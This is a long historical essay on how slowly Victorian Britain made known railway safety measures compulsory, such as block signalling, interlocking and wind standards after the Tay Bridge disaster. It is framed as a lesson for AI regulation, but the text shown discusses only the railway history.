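# How long British railways took to require known safety measures, and what that implies for AI

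## How Britain regulated railway safety, and how to measure a delay

Government regulation of railway safety in Britain began in 1840, when Parliament authorised the Board of Trade, the department responsible for commerce, to appoint inspectors of railways. For most of the next fifty years these officers, the Inspectorate, investigated accidents and recommended remedies to private companies, which could ignore the advice. Some of these remedies had worked on individual lines for decades before the law required them everywhere. The length and causes of those delays bear on whether governments can now wait for accidents to show them which precautions to require for artificial intelligence (AI).

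### Why trains collide

An engine driver who sees an obstacle can only stop, whereas a ship's captain or a coachman can steer round it. The rails fix the driver's course, and someone else chooses his route where the track divides. In *The First Principles of Railway Signalling*, the signal engineer Byles (1910) argued that signals are needed because drivers cannot control their course, trains are too heavy and fast to stop suddenly, and trains of very different speeds have to use the same rails.

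Steel wheels have little grip on steel rails, which is why a fairly weak engine can haul a long train and why the train cannot brake hard. *Is Lawrence Lessig's concept of "code v law" anticipated by the development...*, an essay comparing railway and internet regulation, gives the worst-case stopping distances that engineers use to place signals on level track as 1,218 metres at 70 miles an hour and 2,041 metres at 100. In the mid-nineteenth century, a train going only 30 miles an hour might fail to stop within a kilometre. A driver cannot see nearly that far round a curve or in fog, so he needs somebody to tell him well in advance that the line is blocked.

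The first railways relied on a timetable and on men called policemen, who stood at stations and junctions and signalled trains to stop if something was in the way. As traffic grew, the companies turned to time interval working, which means letting one train follow another after a set number of minutes without knowing whether the first has cleared the line. Typically the policeman showed a danger signal for five minutes after a train had passed and a caution signal for a while longer. He then signalled that the line was clear, even if the first train had broken down two miles on. The royal train ran under the same system. In 1864 an inspector reporting to the Board of Trade noted that a special train had left Ascot five minutes behind the royal train and that the gap had later shrunk to three.

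Engineers had better methods by then. The block system divides a line into sections and admits a train to a section only after the previous train has left it. Interlocking mechanically prevents a signalman from setting conflicting signals and points (the movable rails that turn a train from one track to another). A continuous brake acts on every vehicle of a train, and the crew can work it from one place.

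### What the inspectors could order, and what they could only suggest

The Inspectorate gained its powers in stages. The UK Parliament's *Railway Regulation Act 1840* required companies to give the Board of Trade a month's notice before opening a line and, when asked, to report all accidents that caused personal injury. It also let inspectors enter any railway at reasonable times and examine its works, stations, engines and carriages. But the Board could not stop a company from opening a new line that an inspector thought dangerous.

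Parliament closed that gap two years later. Under the *Railway Regulation Act 1842*, if an inspector reported in writing that incomplete works or insufficient staffing would endanger the public, the Board could postpone a line's opening for up to a month. It could postpone it again after each further inspection for as long as the danger lasted, and a company that opened in defiance of the order owed £20 for each day the line ran. The Board used this power, for example, in the summer of 1858, when it twice postponed the opening of a line in County Down, according to the Board of Trade's *Reports of Inspections of New Lines of Railway*.

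The inspectors had inquired into accidents since the 1840s, but they had no clear legal authority to do so until Parliament passed the *Regulation of Railways Act, 1871*. The Act let an inspector summon a company's staff and demand its books and papers. After a serious accident, the Board could also order a formal investigation in open court, with witnesses on oath. But under the Act, no inspector could "exercise any powers of interference in the affairs of any company."

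The officers could delay the opening of a new line, but once a line was open they could only advise. In an 1865 debate recorded in Hansard, Mr Bentinck, the MP for West Norfolk, who had chaired a Commons committee on railway accidents, called the law "anomalous" and nearly absurd for this reason. In 1910, Byles described the same "curious anomaly" from an engineer's perspective. A quiet new branch would open with every modern appliance, while an old trunk line with far more traffic could run without any of them, and the Board could not order a change even when the lack of an appliance had caused an accident.

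A company could also pass inspection, open its line, and then alter it. The accident at Abergele in north Wales, which Sir Henry Selwin-Ibbetson recalled to the Commons in March 1871, according to Hansard, involved a siding that the company had built after the line opened and was working without the Board's sanction. That August, Parliament extended the opening power to new stations, junctions and extra tracks on lines already in use, but not to existing equipment. When MPs pressed for compulsion in 1873, Hansard records, the President of the Board of Trade replied that only Parliament, not his department, could impose such conditions on the companies. Parliament did so for the three Victorian measures in 1889.

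### Who the inspectors were

In an 1899 Commons answer printed in Hansard, the President of the Board of Trade confirmed that every railway inspector up to then had come from the Royal Engineers, the army's engineering corps. The first, Sir Frederic Smith, held the title of Inspector General. The 1840 Act gave inspectors some independence from the railway companies by barring anyone who had been a director of one, or had held a post in one, within the previous year.

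Britain never had many railway inspecting officers. In 1847, according to Hansard, a minister said that the law required two and that two had been appointed. Three or four at a time was usual later in the century, and Hansard gives a total of eight in 1924, including assistants. Each officer had a heavy workload. Charles Hutchinson, who served from 1867 to 1895, carried out 6,500 inspections and 1,100 accident inquiries, according to Steamindex's *Inspecting Officers (Railways)*. That is an average of four or five inspections a week and a new accident inquiry every nine or ten days.

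Railway people complained that the Board appointed inspectors who had never helped to build a mile of line to oversee men who had built many, and the MP who seconded Bentinck's motion in 1865 made the point in almost those terms. Inspectors might also have gone easy on companies that could later hire them. The 1840 Act restricted the appointment of railway men as inspectors, but it did not restrict inspectors from leaving to work for the railways. Captain Coddington, an inspector from 1844, left after three years to become general manager of the Caledonian Railway, one of several companies that had approached him while he was in office. However, the reports that Selwin-Ibbetson quoted in 1871 do not read as if inspectors were going easy on the companies. Colonel Rich wrote after Abergele that he feared the companies printed good rules mainly to have something to show when breaking them led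 to an accident.

### From the accident to Parliament

Under the 1842 Act, a company had forty-eight hours to tell the Board of Trade of any accident that seriously injured a member of the public using the line. The Board then sent an inspector, who looked at the track and rolling stock and questioned the staff. Before 1871 he did this with the company's consent. According to Hansard, Thomas Milner Gibson, President of the Board, admitted in 1861 that the inquiries were "made on sufferance", but added that the companies had shown no unwillingness to give information.

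The inspector reported the causes and his recommendations to the Board. In the 1865 debate, Milner Gibson described the next steps. The Board sent the report to the company, which could dispute the inspector's statements and take the precautions he proposed. The Board then laid the report before Parliament and published it. After 1871 the law required publication. According to Hansard, a minister told the Commons in 1887 that inspectors generally referred back to similar advice in their earlier reports. This could create a written record of a company's neglect.

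This procedure did not oblige the company to act. Milner Gibson believed that publication would "bring public opinion to bear" on the directors. Companies also had a financial reason to act. Another member pointed out in the same debate that injured passengers used facts the inspectors had uncovered when they sued for damages.

Publicity and advice sometimes worked, at least early on. The Peel Web's *Railway accidents* reprints a Board of Trade report of February 1842 on the first accident returns. In the eight months from August 1840, there were seventeen accidents in which a train or engine caught up with another on the same line and hit it. In the following nine months there were five. The officials gave much of the credit to precautions that the Inspector General had suggested, among them fixed signals at stations, better tail lamps and proper timetables. They were assessing their own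 work, and the figures cover only seventeen months, but the drop is large.

Those precautions were cheap, but the block system required telegraph instruments and signalmen all along a line, and there the record is much poorer. Selwin-Ibbetson counted twenty-eight occasions in 1868 and 1869 on which inspectors had recommended it to boards of directors, and twenty-five more in 1870. Mr Grierson of the Great Western Railway had told a parliamentary committee that a Board of Trade recommendation had never been his company's reason for adopting the system on any part of its line. The company did use it on 368 of its 1,387 miles, so it evidently saw some merit in the system, but it decided for itself where and when to adopt it.

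### The four dates

Four dates are usually enough to measure how late a safety rule came. The first working use is the date when a measure enters regular service on some line. The first official recommendation is the date when an official investigator states its value. The mandate is the date when a legal duty, or an official order backed by law, obliges companies to adopt it. General use is the date when practically all the lines or trains that need the measure have it. The delays are the gaps between these dates. A measure that has passed the first two dates is a known fix.

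The length of the delay depends heavily on the starting date chosen. For the block system, one could start with the electric telegraph, which its inventors patented in 1837 and a railway first used for signalling in 1844, according to the essay on Lessig. Byles dates the block system itself to about 1850. The inspector who wrote about the royal train in 1864 argued in print that keeping a space between trains would prevent one from running into the train ahead if the rules were faithfully kept, whereas such collisions often happened under a time interval. The 1889 Act gave the Board the power to order a company to adopt the block system within a set time, according to the text in the Irish Statute Book.

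| Starting point | Year | Years until the 1889 Act |
|---|---|---|
| Patent on the electric telegraph | 1837 | 52 |
| First use of the telegraph for railway signalling | 1844 | 45 |
| Idea of the block system | about 1850 | about 39 |
| An inspector's printed statement of its value | 1864 | 25 |

The longest of these figures is more than double the shortest, and each is correct for what it measures. The last also depends on how thoroughly one searches. If an inspector turned out to have written the same thing ten years earlier, the delay would be thirty-five years.

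An official recommendation is still a better starting point for measuring delay than an invention. A patent on the telegraph gave nobody a reason to change how a railway ran. Even the first use of block working was a poor guide, because some companies doubted that they could keep each section for one train and separated trains partly by distance and partly by time. Collisions followed, and people blamed the block system. A director who hesitated in 1850 could therefore have been honestly unsure. That is less plausible for a director who had a report from a disinterested engineer saying that a method already used on other lines would have prevented the collision on his. From then on, the delay was a matter of cost, will and law rather than knowledge. Reports also carry dates and survive in print, while the "first" use of almost anything is open to dispute.

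Inspectors' recommendations usually came out of accidents. An inspector sent to a collision wrote about what would have prevented it, and a danger that had not yet killed anybody might go without comment for years. Measuring a delay from the recommendation therefore leaves out the time it took for harm to draw official attention, and understates how long a usable remedy went unused. For this reason, the report also measures from the date of first working use.

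Choosing the end date of the delay takes the same care. In Byles's account, the leading companies had established the block system on their main lines by about 1870, but it covered every passenger line only after Parliament acted in 1889. Passengers from London to a large city may have had its protection for nearly two decades before the mandate, while passengers on backward branch lines had none. The gap between recommendation and mandate thus shows how long the law let the slowest companies run without the system, and it can overstate the danger to the average traveller.

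## Requirements enforced on new lines before they opened

Inspectors could only advise a company about its existing lines, but they could stop it from opening a new one. New lines are therefore a useful comparison, because the same inspectors asked the same companies for much the same equipment, with legal force behind the request. They were getting some of it about thirty years before the 1889 Act extended legal requirements to the rest of the network.

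### How an opening inspection worked

Besides the month's notice of opening, a company gave the Board of Trade a second notice ten days before the works would be ready, according to Byles. Goods trains needed no approval. Ross explained in *British Railways* (1904) that companies almost always ran them as soon as the rails were down, because the traffic consolidated the track bed and embankments. An inspector had to certify the line before the first passenger train ran. By Ross's time, the inspector checked the strength of the bridges, the position of the points and signals, the interlocking and the layout of the stations. If he reported danger, the Board could postpone the opening, a power backed by the daily fine.

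The Board often postponed openings. Galton's *Report to the Lords of the Committee of Privy Council for Trade*, which covers 1858, lists nearly forty stretches of line that the Board held back because the construction or the arrangements for running trains were incomplete. Companies opened 426 miles that year, so postponement seems to have been an ordinary part of building a railway.

The Board of Trade twice postponed the opening of the County Down line from Comber to Ballynahinch that summer, and its papers show how detailed the inspections were. In June, Captain Tyler found rails not fully bolted down, rock cuttings too close to the carriages and no signals at Comber junction, and he wanted a change to the ironwork of a bridge. In July, Colonel Yolland found much of this still undone. The signalman could not see some of the distant signals, which warn a driver that he may have to stop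 at the next signal, so Yolland wanted repeating signals for those. He also wanted the handles of the distant signals brought together beside the station signals, and the signals hung so that they would go to danger if a wire broke. In August, Captain Ross still found signals missing, and the Board postponed the opening again. The company had done the work by the end of the month.

The last obstacle was a mix-up over two roads near Saintfield. Parliament had allowed a level crossing at one but not the other, and the company had built a bridge at the first and a level crossing at the second. The directors said this was an honest mistake and told Ross that the townspeople rather preferred the crossing. In September the Board let the line open on condition that the company immediately start building the missing bridge, which its engineer estimated would cost £1,600 to £2,000.

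These powers took up a good deal of the inspectors' time. Three officers made five visits to this short line in about ten weeks. Parliament adjusted the procedure in 1873. Under the *Railway Regulation Act (Returns of Signal Arrangements, Working, & C.) 1873*, as published in the Irish Statute Book, the Board's next step after a first postponement depended partly on whether the company had stated that it had met the inspector's demands.

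### When the inspectors first asked for each measure

Byles wrote that the Board at first told each company beforehand what the inspecting officer would expect to find, and later put these expectations into a general memorandum, which it sent to all the companies and revised from time to time. He did not say when the Board first issued the memorandum, or when it first included interlocking or the block system. A National Archives catalogue entry, *Publications entitled "Requirements of the Board of Trade in regard to opening of..."*, covers printed versions from 1867 to 1928, so the Board was publishing its requirements by 1867 at the latest. Individual cases give earlier dates.

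An inspector could require a way of working as well as equipment, and could withhold his certificate until the company promised in writing to follow it. In June 1858, Tyler noted that he was still waiting for "the necessary certificate" about the safe working of the Comber line, which had a single track. A few days later the company's chairman and secretary signed an undertaking never to have more than one engine in steam on the line at a time, unless two were coupled together in one train. This is the principle of the block system in its simplest form, with the whole line as one section and no need for a telegraph. The Board repeated the condition when it let the line open. It is less clear when inspectors first demanded the full block system on double lines, where companies need it to keep trains that follow one another apart.

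The earliest case for interlocking comes from the engineer R. C. Rapier's *On the Fixed Signals of Railways* (1874), which traces the first interlocking of points with signals to East Retford in 1852. In 1859, a signalling firm put up a frame at Willesden Junction that Rapier believed was the first to interlock the signal and point controls in one apparatus. According to Rapier, Colonel Yolland, an inspector, suggested the interlocking. Rapier did not say that Yolland made it a condition of approval, so the case shows only that an inspector was pressing for interlocking at a busy junction by 1859.

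| What the inspectors asked for | Dated case | Years until the 1889 Act |
|---|---|---|
| A written promise to run one train at a time on a single line | 1858, Comber to Ballynahinch | 31 |
| Signal handles brought together, and signals that go to danger if a wire breaks | 1858, Comber to Ballynahinch | 31 |
| Interlocking of points and signals | 1859, Willesden Junction | 30 |
| Printed requirements for new lines generally | 1867 at the latest | 22 |

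Earlier cases may well exist, in which case the gaps would be longer.

Legal power explains only part of the thirty-year difference, because new lines were also easier to equip. Rapier estimated that interlocking and block instruments would cost about £250 a mile across fourteen companies, on top of the cost of the signals. Those companies had spent an average of about £40,000 a mile on their railways, so the extra was roughly 0.6 per cent. A company building a line could add this to the capital it was already raising and fit the apparatus before any train ran. On an old line, it had to find the money separately and rebuild its junctions between trains. Still, the cost was small, and because the Board could refuse to let a new line open, nobody had to persuade the directors to pay it.

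According to Byles, the Board's memoranda generally followed the best practice of the leading railways, and the inspectors never tried to insist on an appliance that had not stood the test of experience. These advance requirements carried the methods of the best companies to the smaller and less progressive ones, but they could not protect passengers from a danger that no company had yet learned to control.

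### What the exemption left out

Most of the railway had opened before the inspectors had settled what to ask for. At the end of 1858 the United Kingdom had about 9,500 miles open, of which that year's new lines made up less than 5 per cent. By Galton's figures, 372 of the 426 new miles (87 per cent) had only one track, compared with about a third of the whole network. Lines authorised since 1848 had cost about £10,500 a mile, against an average of £34,000 for all railways. They were mostly lightly built, and many were rural branches. The inspectors' strongest powers therefore applied mainly where there were fewest trains to collide. The trunk routes out of London, where fast expresses followed slow goods trains on the same rails, had opened years before.

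In a speech to the House of Lords in April 1877, recorded in Hansard, Viscount Bury said that no railway could open without a certificate from the Board, but that the Board could not "command anything to be done" about how the railways were run. He thought this arrangement was right and that the companies should carry the whole responsibility for safety.

After 1871 the exemption shrank a little whenever a company added to an old line, because the inspecting officer could then ask for modern equipment in the new work. Byles noted that the Board usually let companies use small alterations at once, provided they carried out whatever the inspector later required. This gradually brought parts of the old network up to date. It also gave companies a reason to leave an old junction alone, since improving it would end its exemption. It is hard to say how often directors acted on that reasoning.

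The busiest routes were not necessarily the most dangerous. Rapier wrote in 1874 that the chief English railways had already adopted block working and interlocking on the busiest parts of their lines because experience had shown they were necessary. But directors could choose whether to install them on old lines, whereas inspectors would not let a new line open without them. Even after the 1889 Act, as Byles pointed out in 1910, the Board could require some appliances on new lines that it had no power to require on old ones.

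### The Tay Bridge

An opening inspection could also fail, and the best-known case is the Tay Bridge. Sir Thomas Bouch designed the bridge, which carried a single track over the Firth of Tay to Dundee and, at just over two miles, was then the longest in the world. The Victorian Web reprints long extracts from writing about the bridge, including an account by Albert Grothe, who managed its construction, and the two reports by Yolland and colleagues, the court that investigated its fall.

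General Hutchinson inspected the finished bridge over three days in February 1878. He sent six coupled locomotives, each weighing 73 tons, across at 40 miles an hour. The girders bent only moderately, the bridge shook a little, and he saw no looseness in the cross bracing, the diagonal ironwork that held the columns of each pier together. On 5 March he reported that he saw no reason for the Board to object to passenger traffic. He suggested a speed limit of 25 miles an hour and regular checks that the river was not scouring the foundations. He also wanted, if possible, to watch the effect of a high wind while a train was crossing.

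The bridge opened on 1 June 1878. On the evening of 28 December 1879, in a strong gale blowing almost directly across it, thirteen spans fell into the firth with a train inside them. Ticket collectors put the number on board at 74 or 75, and nobody survived.

The court's members were Henry Rothery, the Commissioner of Wrecks; William Barlow, a civil engineer; and Yolland, by then the Chief Inspector of Railways, whose own colleague had passed the bridge. According to *Tom Martin's Tay Bridge Disaster Web Pages*, the members agreed that the cross bracing and its fastenings were too weak for the force of the gale. Rothery wrote that the bridge was "badly designed, badly constructed, and badly maintained" and that Bouch was mainly to blame for all three. By Rothery's account, Yolland and Barlow did not disagree about Bouch but thought the court's job was only to report the causes and circumstances.

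Bouch asked for advice on how much wind pressure to allow for and used the lowest figure he was given, 10 pounds per square foot, according to Martin's *Wind Theory*. French and American engineers were then using 40 to 50. Bouch's figure broke no British rule. Yolland and Barlow reported, in a passage quoted in the Open University's *Conclusion of the BoT enquiry*, that the Board had issued no requirement on wind pressure and that the engineering profession had no understood rule about it either. They recommended that the Board take steps to establish one.

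This is why Hutchinson's inspection missed the fault. He had thought of wind, since he asked to see a train cross the bridge in it, but nobody in Britain had written a standard for the wind pressure the piers should withstand, and his test with the locomotives measured only how the bridge carried weight. He could have held up the opening over a missing signal, because the Board's requirements covered signals, but he had no wind standard to enforce, only a wish to come back on a stormy day.

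A required wind allowance of 40 or 50 pounds per square foot would have forced Bouch to use much stronger bracing on the Tay Bridge. That might have made up for some bad ironwork, but it would not have ensured proper supervision after the bridge opened. The court thought that the piers could have survived that night's gale, though with little to spare, if the company had built and maintained the bracing properly. Rothery listed faults that no rule about wind would have exposed. The iron lugs that held the bracing ties bore only a third of the load that their size implied, the ties had worked loose, and nobody effectively supervised the ironwork. He also thought that trains had strained the bridge by running too fast through its high central girders. According to the Open University, Benjamin Baker examined exposed structures nearby and concluded that the wind pressure had not exceeded 15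 pounds per square foot. If he was right, the pressure was at most 50% higher than Bouch had assumed, and poor workmanship did much of the damage. Martin holds that the design was so weak that a stronger gale would have brought the bridge down later anyway.

A committee appointed by the Board reported in 1881, about a year after the court, and recommended that designers of railway bridges allow for a wind pressure of 56 pounds per square foot, more than five times Bouch's figure. The Board could apply this to new bridges without a new Act because it could already refuse to let them open. That helps to explain why the standard took about a year, while interlocking on existing lines took thirty. The response looks slower when measured from the earlier practice of engineers in France and America, who were already allowing for four or five times as much wind pressure as Bouch.

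Parliament also told the Board of Trade to inspect the new bridge over the Forth directly at every stage of construction, rather than once at the end. After the disaster, the promoters had dropped Bouch's plan for the bridge and taken up Baker's.

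## Block signalling and interlocking on existing lines

Inspectors recommended better methods than time interval working for existing lines well before the royal train report of 1864. In an accident report to the Board of Trade in March 1856, Captain Henry Tyler recommended working a line by telegraph so that no two trains were ever between the same two telegraph stations. In 1889 Parliament gave the Board power to order this, so the delay from official recommendation to mandate was at least thirty-three years, not the twenty-five counted from the 1864 report.

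### How the time interval failed

Tyler was investigating a collision near Bangor in north Wales. At 11.33 p.m. on 10 March a goods train left Conway for Bangor, 14¼ miles away, at about 20 miles an hour. The mail train followed seventeen minutes later at 40. By then the goods train was 5⅔ miles ahead, and the mail closed the gap at 20 miles an hour, so it needed another seventeen minutes to catch up. The two should therefore have met 11⅓ miles from Conway, about three miles short of Bangor. In general, if a train running at w miles an hour starts t hours after a slower train running at v, it catches up after a distance of

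d = t × v × w / (w − v)

The collision happened a mile or so farther on, because the drivers did not keep exactly to their usual speeds, and it killed an assistant brakesman riding in the goods van. The signalman at Conway had broken no rule, because the company required an interval of only five minutes. With that interval, the same two trains would have met after 3⅓ miles.

A longer interval would have prevented that collision, but it could not protect a train that broke down. In October 1856 a cattle train from Holyhead waited twenty minutes at Tamworth to let one from Liverpool get well ahead. The gap shrank to seven minutes at Nuneaton and to five at a level crossing about ten miles from Rugby. Near Rugby the Liverpool train's engine failed and the train slowed to walking pace on a curve. Its fireman and guard ran back to warn the Holyhead train, but they had covered only 50 or 60 yards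 when it came round the bend. The Holyhead driver could not see the train ahead until he was within 250 yards of it.

A time interval between trains can be enforced only where a man stands with a signal. Between those places nobody knows how far apart the trains are, and no number of minutes is certain to be enough. Tyler recalled that at Straffan in Ireland, a goods train running half an hour behind a passenger train hit it after it had broken down on a straight stretch of line three miles long, and fifteen people died.

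In December 1856 Tyler reported on a collision at Denton, near Manchester, where two coupled engines had followed four minutes behind a passenger train in dense fog. A twelve-year-old girl died. Tyler called the five-minute interval "a most inefficient protection" and told the London and North Western Railway that this was its fourth such case in four months. The Board had already written to the directors on 4 November to say that an interval of space would have prevented the Rugby collision.

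The company's general manager objected that the telegraph might prevent one kind of accident but cause another, because drivers would often see a danger signal change to clear as they approached and would learn to wait a moment before braking. Colonel Wynne, another inspector, agreed that this could happen, and thought it had happened that month at Nash Mills, where an express failed to stop short of a broken-down coal train. He proposed better brakes and more care in sending slow trains out ahead of fast ones, and added that other lines used the telegraph as extensively without these troubles. According to Hansard, Bentinck had heard by March 1861 that the company's directors now thought the system indispensable and were installing it on a large scale.

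### How the block system and interlocking work

Suppose a train passes signal box A on its way to box B. The signalman at A puts his signal to danger and tells B by telegraph that the train is coming. He keeps the signal at danger until B reports that the train has passed. If the train breaks down on the way, B has nothing to report, so the next train waits at A, however long the delay. The same rule keeps a fast train from catching up with a slower one ahead. Under time interval working, by contrast, the signal goes back to clear after a set time unless somebody learns of a problem.

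Both the apparatus and the method already existed in 1856. The Blackwall Railway in London had used electricity to signal its trains since 1840, according to the *Historical Sketch* in a signalling manual. The essay on Lessig puts the first use four years later. The Great Northern worked the full block system between London and Hatfield, and Wynne praised it for this in the month of Tyler's first recommendation. The London and North Western had a looser version, which let a second train into an occupied section once the signalman had cautioned the driver. Railwaymen later called the strict form the absolute block and the loose form the permissive block, and the railway company booklet *Train Signalling* still used both terms.

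The block system keeps trains apart on plain track. Interlocking guards against mistakes at junctions, where a signalman can send a train the wrong way or signal two trains on to the same rails. He works the points and signals from levers in a single frame, and metal bars connect the levers so that some positions lock others. He has to set the points for the main line before he can clear its signal. Once he has cleared it, he cannot move those points or clear a signal for any conflicting route until he has put the first signal back to danger.

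In the Board of Trade's *Report upon the Accidents which have occurred on Railways* for 1856, Captain Galton counted ten accidents at facing points, where an approaching train can take either of two routes. At Deptford a train went through such points on to the wrong line and met an oncoming train. Galton urged companies to hold or lock these points and to attach a signal that showed which way they were set. This fell short of interlocking, because a man could still clear two conflicting signals. By 1861 Tyler was recommending interlocking, and he often cited the junctions of the London, Brighton and South Coast Railway, which its foreman John Saxby had equipped, as an example to other companies.

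### The Clayton Tunnel collision

The same company was responsible for Clayton Tunnel, which is about a mile and a quarter long and five miles north of Brighton on the line to London. The company used the block system for about 20 miles at the London end of this line and the time interval on the other 33, except in the tunnel. The web page *1861 Clayton Tunnel* reprints an adapted version of Tyler's report on what happened there.

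A signalman stood at each end of the tunnel, Killick at the south and Brown at the north. Killick telegraphed "train in" when a London train entered, and Brown telegraphed "train out" when it left. The telegraph had one needle for both tracks, which hung upright between messages, so the men had to remember whether a train was inside. Killick also had a distant signal 300 yards before his hut. A passing engine pressed a treadle that turned the signal to danger, and Killick turned it back to clear by hand.

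On the morning of Sunday 25 August 1861, three trains left Brighton for London within about seven minutes: an excursion from Portsmouth, an excursion from Brighton and the ordinary train. The rule required five minutes between trains, but the station master allowed about three and then about four. Tyler reconstructed the rest as follows.

1. The Portsmouth excursion passed the distant signal and entered the tunnel, but the treadle failed and the signal stayed at clear. Killick did not correct it in time.
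2. The Brighton excursion therefore passed the signal at clear while the Portsmouth train was still in the tunnel. Killick ran out and waved a red flag. The driver saw it just as he was entering the tunnel, stopped inside, and began to back out towards Killick.
3. The Portsmouth excursion left the tunnel and Brown sent "train out". Killick told him that the Brighton excursion had gone in.
4. Killick did not know that the Brighton excursion had stopped. He asked Brown whether the train was out. Brown thought he meant the Portsmouth train and answered yes.
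5. Killick cleared his signal and showed the ordinary train a white flag, which then meant "proceed".

The ordinary train hit the reversing excursion about 200 yards inside the tunnel. Its engine climbed on to the rear carriages and struck the tunnel roof, 24 feet above the ground. Of the 589 passengers in the two trains, 23 died and 176 were injured.

Brown maintained that Killick had asked the question only after the crash. Tyler found Killick more believable, partly because two witnesses from the Brighton excursion supported other parts of his account. It also seemed unlikely that Killick would have cleared his signal without the mistaken answer.

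The Spectator blamed the practice of squeezing excursions in between the regular trains, and did not think the failed signal could be the real cause. The crowding did leave Killick little time to think, but Tyler put most of the blame on the method of working. He thought each track should have had its own needle, which the signalman would pin at "line blocked" while a train was in the section. Brown would then have been looking at a needle pinned for the Brighton excursion when the question came. Tyler also wanted written records of every train and message, and block working all the way from Brighton. He thought block working would probably need no extra signalmen, because the company could move Brown north to the next station and Killick a little nearer to Brighton.

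The Clayton collision also gave opponents of the telegraph an argument, because it happened on the only part of the line between Brighton and the next station that had a telegraph. Tyler replied that bad telegraph methods had caused accidents that then prejudiced managers against the telegraph altogether. The arrangement in the tunnel had worked for eight or nine years without a collision, and the company had left it alone "as long as nothing occurred particularly to direct attention to it". According to *1861 Clayton Tunnel*, the company answered the recommendation by saying that more mechanical safeguards would make the men less alert, and did not act on it at the time. Prosecutors charged the assistant station master with manslaughter, but the jury at Lewes threw out the case.

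### Parliament's response, 1858 to 1873

Three years before the collision, a Commons Select Committee chaired by Bentinck had examined railway accidents. Six of its eleven members had direct connections with railway companies. According to Hansard, Bentinck read parts of the committee's report to the House in March 1861. The committee thought that most accidents were collisions, and that telegraphing to confirm the line was clear before dispatching a train would be a very effective way to prevent them. It concluded that the Board of Trade should ask Parliament for powers to carry out its recommendations.

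Milner Gibson, the President of the Board, replied that the committee had made only two definite recommendations, for legal powers for accident inquiries and for a compulsory means of communication between guard and driver. In his view, it had noted the value of the telegraph without asking for a law about it. The passages that Bentinck read out can be read either way, but in 1865 Milner Gibson listed the telegraph among the recommendations. He also pointed out in 1861 that passenger train accidents had killed 29 people the previous year, out of about 160 million carried. Bentinck had already objected that a low death rate was no reason not to lower it further.

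Bentinck asked again in February 1862, less than six months after Clayton. According to Hansard, Milner Gibson said that the accidents of 1861 had revealed no new circumstances that called for legislation. The Board had sent the railway companies an extract from Tyler's report. There had been fewer accidents in 1861 than in any year since 1851 except 1857 and 1858, although the number of passengers had doubled. He also said that the committee's recommendations would not have prevented the year's two worst accidents, at Clayton and, eight days later, at Kentish Town in London, where sixteen people died.

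The last claim was true of the guard's means of communication and of the inquiry powers. It fits the telegraph recommendation less well, because Tyler had written that proper telegraph working would have made the Clayton collision impossible. But the tunnel already had a telegraph, so a law that only required one would have left Killick and Brown with their single needle. To prevent the collision, Parliament would have had to require the absolute block, with separate instruments for each track, or give the inspectors power to ask for it.

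Three years later Milner Gibson called the telegraph recommendation "very excellent", according to Hansard. He said that the principal railways had already adopted block working and that he had no doubt it would eventually be universal. He did not want a law that would shield companies from their responsibility for safety. He was right that block working would become universal, but he set no date and did not say what would happen to passengers on lines whose directors were slow to adopt it.

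The Board had trouble even finding out how far the block system had spread. According to Hansard, it sent the companies a circular on the subject in 1869, and about three-fifths had replied by July. The following March, a minister explained that a promised return on collisions was late because about half the companies had not supplied the information, Hansard records. In May 1872, according to Hansard, Lord Buckhurst told the Lords that better intervals of space might have helped to prevent 36 of the 61 collisions between following trains in a recent Board report. He quoted Tyler's complaint that inspectors had recommended the block system "constantly, and too much in vain". Hansard's *Railway Accidents Resolution* includes a similar count that an MP gave the Commons in 1873 of accidents that inspectors had attributed to missing safeguards.

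| Missing safeguard | Accidents in 1871 | Accidents in 1872 |
|---|---|---|
| Interlocking | 53 | 42 |
| Block system | 32 | 55 |
| Enough brake power | 6 | 13 |

Private members tried to legislate. Selwin-Ibbetson's bill of 1871 did not become law, and the government's Act of that August did not let inspectors require equipment on existing lines. Earl De La Warr, formerly Lord Buckhurst, then brought a bill on the block system and interlocking before the Lords. According to Disraeli's later account in Hansard, a select committee took expert evidence on the bill and advised against legislation because the chief railways were already making improvements. It preferred that the Board report to Parliament on their progress.

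The government also had practical reasons for caution. According to Hansard, Chichester Fortescue, then President of the Board, said in February 1873 that companies would have to rearrange stations and sidings and in many cases buy land, and that any compulsory law would have to allow them time for this. Before Parliament decided, he wanted to know what the companies had done, and the resulting Act required them to report.

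### What the returns measured

The *Railway Regulation Act (Returns of Signal Arrangements, Working, & C.) 1873*, as printed in the Irish Statute Book, required each company to send the Board a full return by 15 February every year. A company that failed to do so owed up to £5 a day. The first schedule required the number of junctions, crossings and siding connections on passenger lines, and the number of these at which the company had met the inspectors' usual requirements for interlocking, for bringing the levers together, and for safety points on goods lines and sidings. The second schedule required the mileage worked under each system, with a separate column for the absolute block.

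Parliament was comparing existing lines with the standard that inspectors enforced on new ones. A company could face a fine for failing to fill in the form, but not for reporting that none of its junctions met the standard.

How soon passengers were protected depended heavily on the company. The following figures show this, but they are for individual companies at different dates and describe different things, so they do not form a trend.

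| Date | Railway | Extent of the block system |
|---|---|---|
| 1861 | London to Brighton main line | about 20 of 53 miles (38 per cent) |
| About 1870 | Great Western | 368 of 1,387 miles (27 per cent) |
| End of 1890 | Great Northern of Ireland | 14 per cent of double line, under 9 per cent of single line |

The Irish company's figures come from a question to the President of the Board in June 1891, recorded in Hansard, and the questioner called its share the smallest of any considerable railway in the United Kingdom. It had interlocked 125 of its 473 junctions and connections, or 26 per cent. During 1890 it had added the absolute block to 16 of its 541 miles, a rate at which it would have needed nearly thirty years to finish. This was after seventeen years of annual returns and more than a year after Parliament passed the 1889 Act. Publicity may have hurried companies that cared about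 their reputation, but it evidently had little effect on this one.

The four dates for the two measures on existing lines are as follows.

| | Block system | Interlocking |
|---|---|---|
| First working use | between 1844 and about 1850 | 1852 |
| First official recommendation, at the latest | 1856 | 1861 |
| Mandate | 1889 | 1889 |
| General use | after 1890 | after 1890 |
| Years from recommendation to mandate | 33 | 28 |

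### Abbots Ripton

Some companies that adopted the block system found that it could fail. On 21 January 1876, in heavy snow, a coal train on the Great Northern main line was backing into a siding at Abbots Ripton, near Huntingdon, to let an express from Scotland pass. The signalmen had set their signals to danger, but snow and ice had jammed the arms at clear. The express ran into the coal train, and a second express, from London, then hit the wreckage.

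Block working requires one signalman to send a message, another to pull a lever, a wire to move an arm and a driver to see it. At Abbots Ripton the signalmen did their part, but the signal equipment outdoors failed. The failure was dangerous because the railway left signals at clear unless there was a train to stop, so an arm that jammed in its usual position signalled trains to proceed. Afterwards it became standard practice to keep signals at danger and clear them only to let a train pass.

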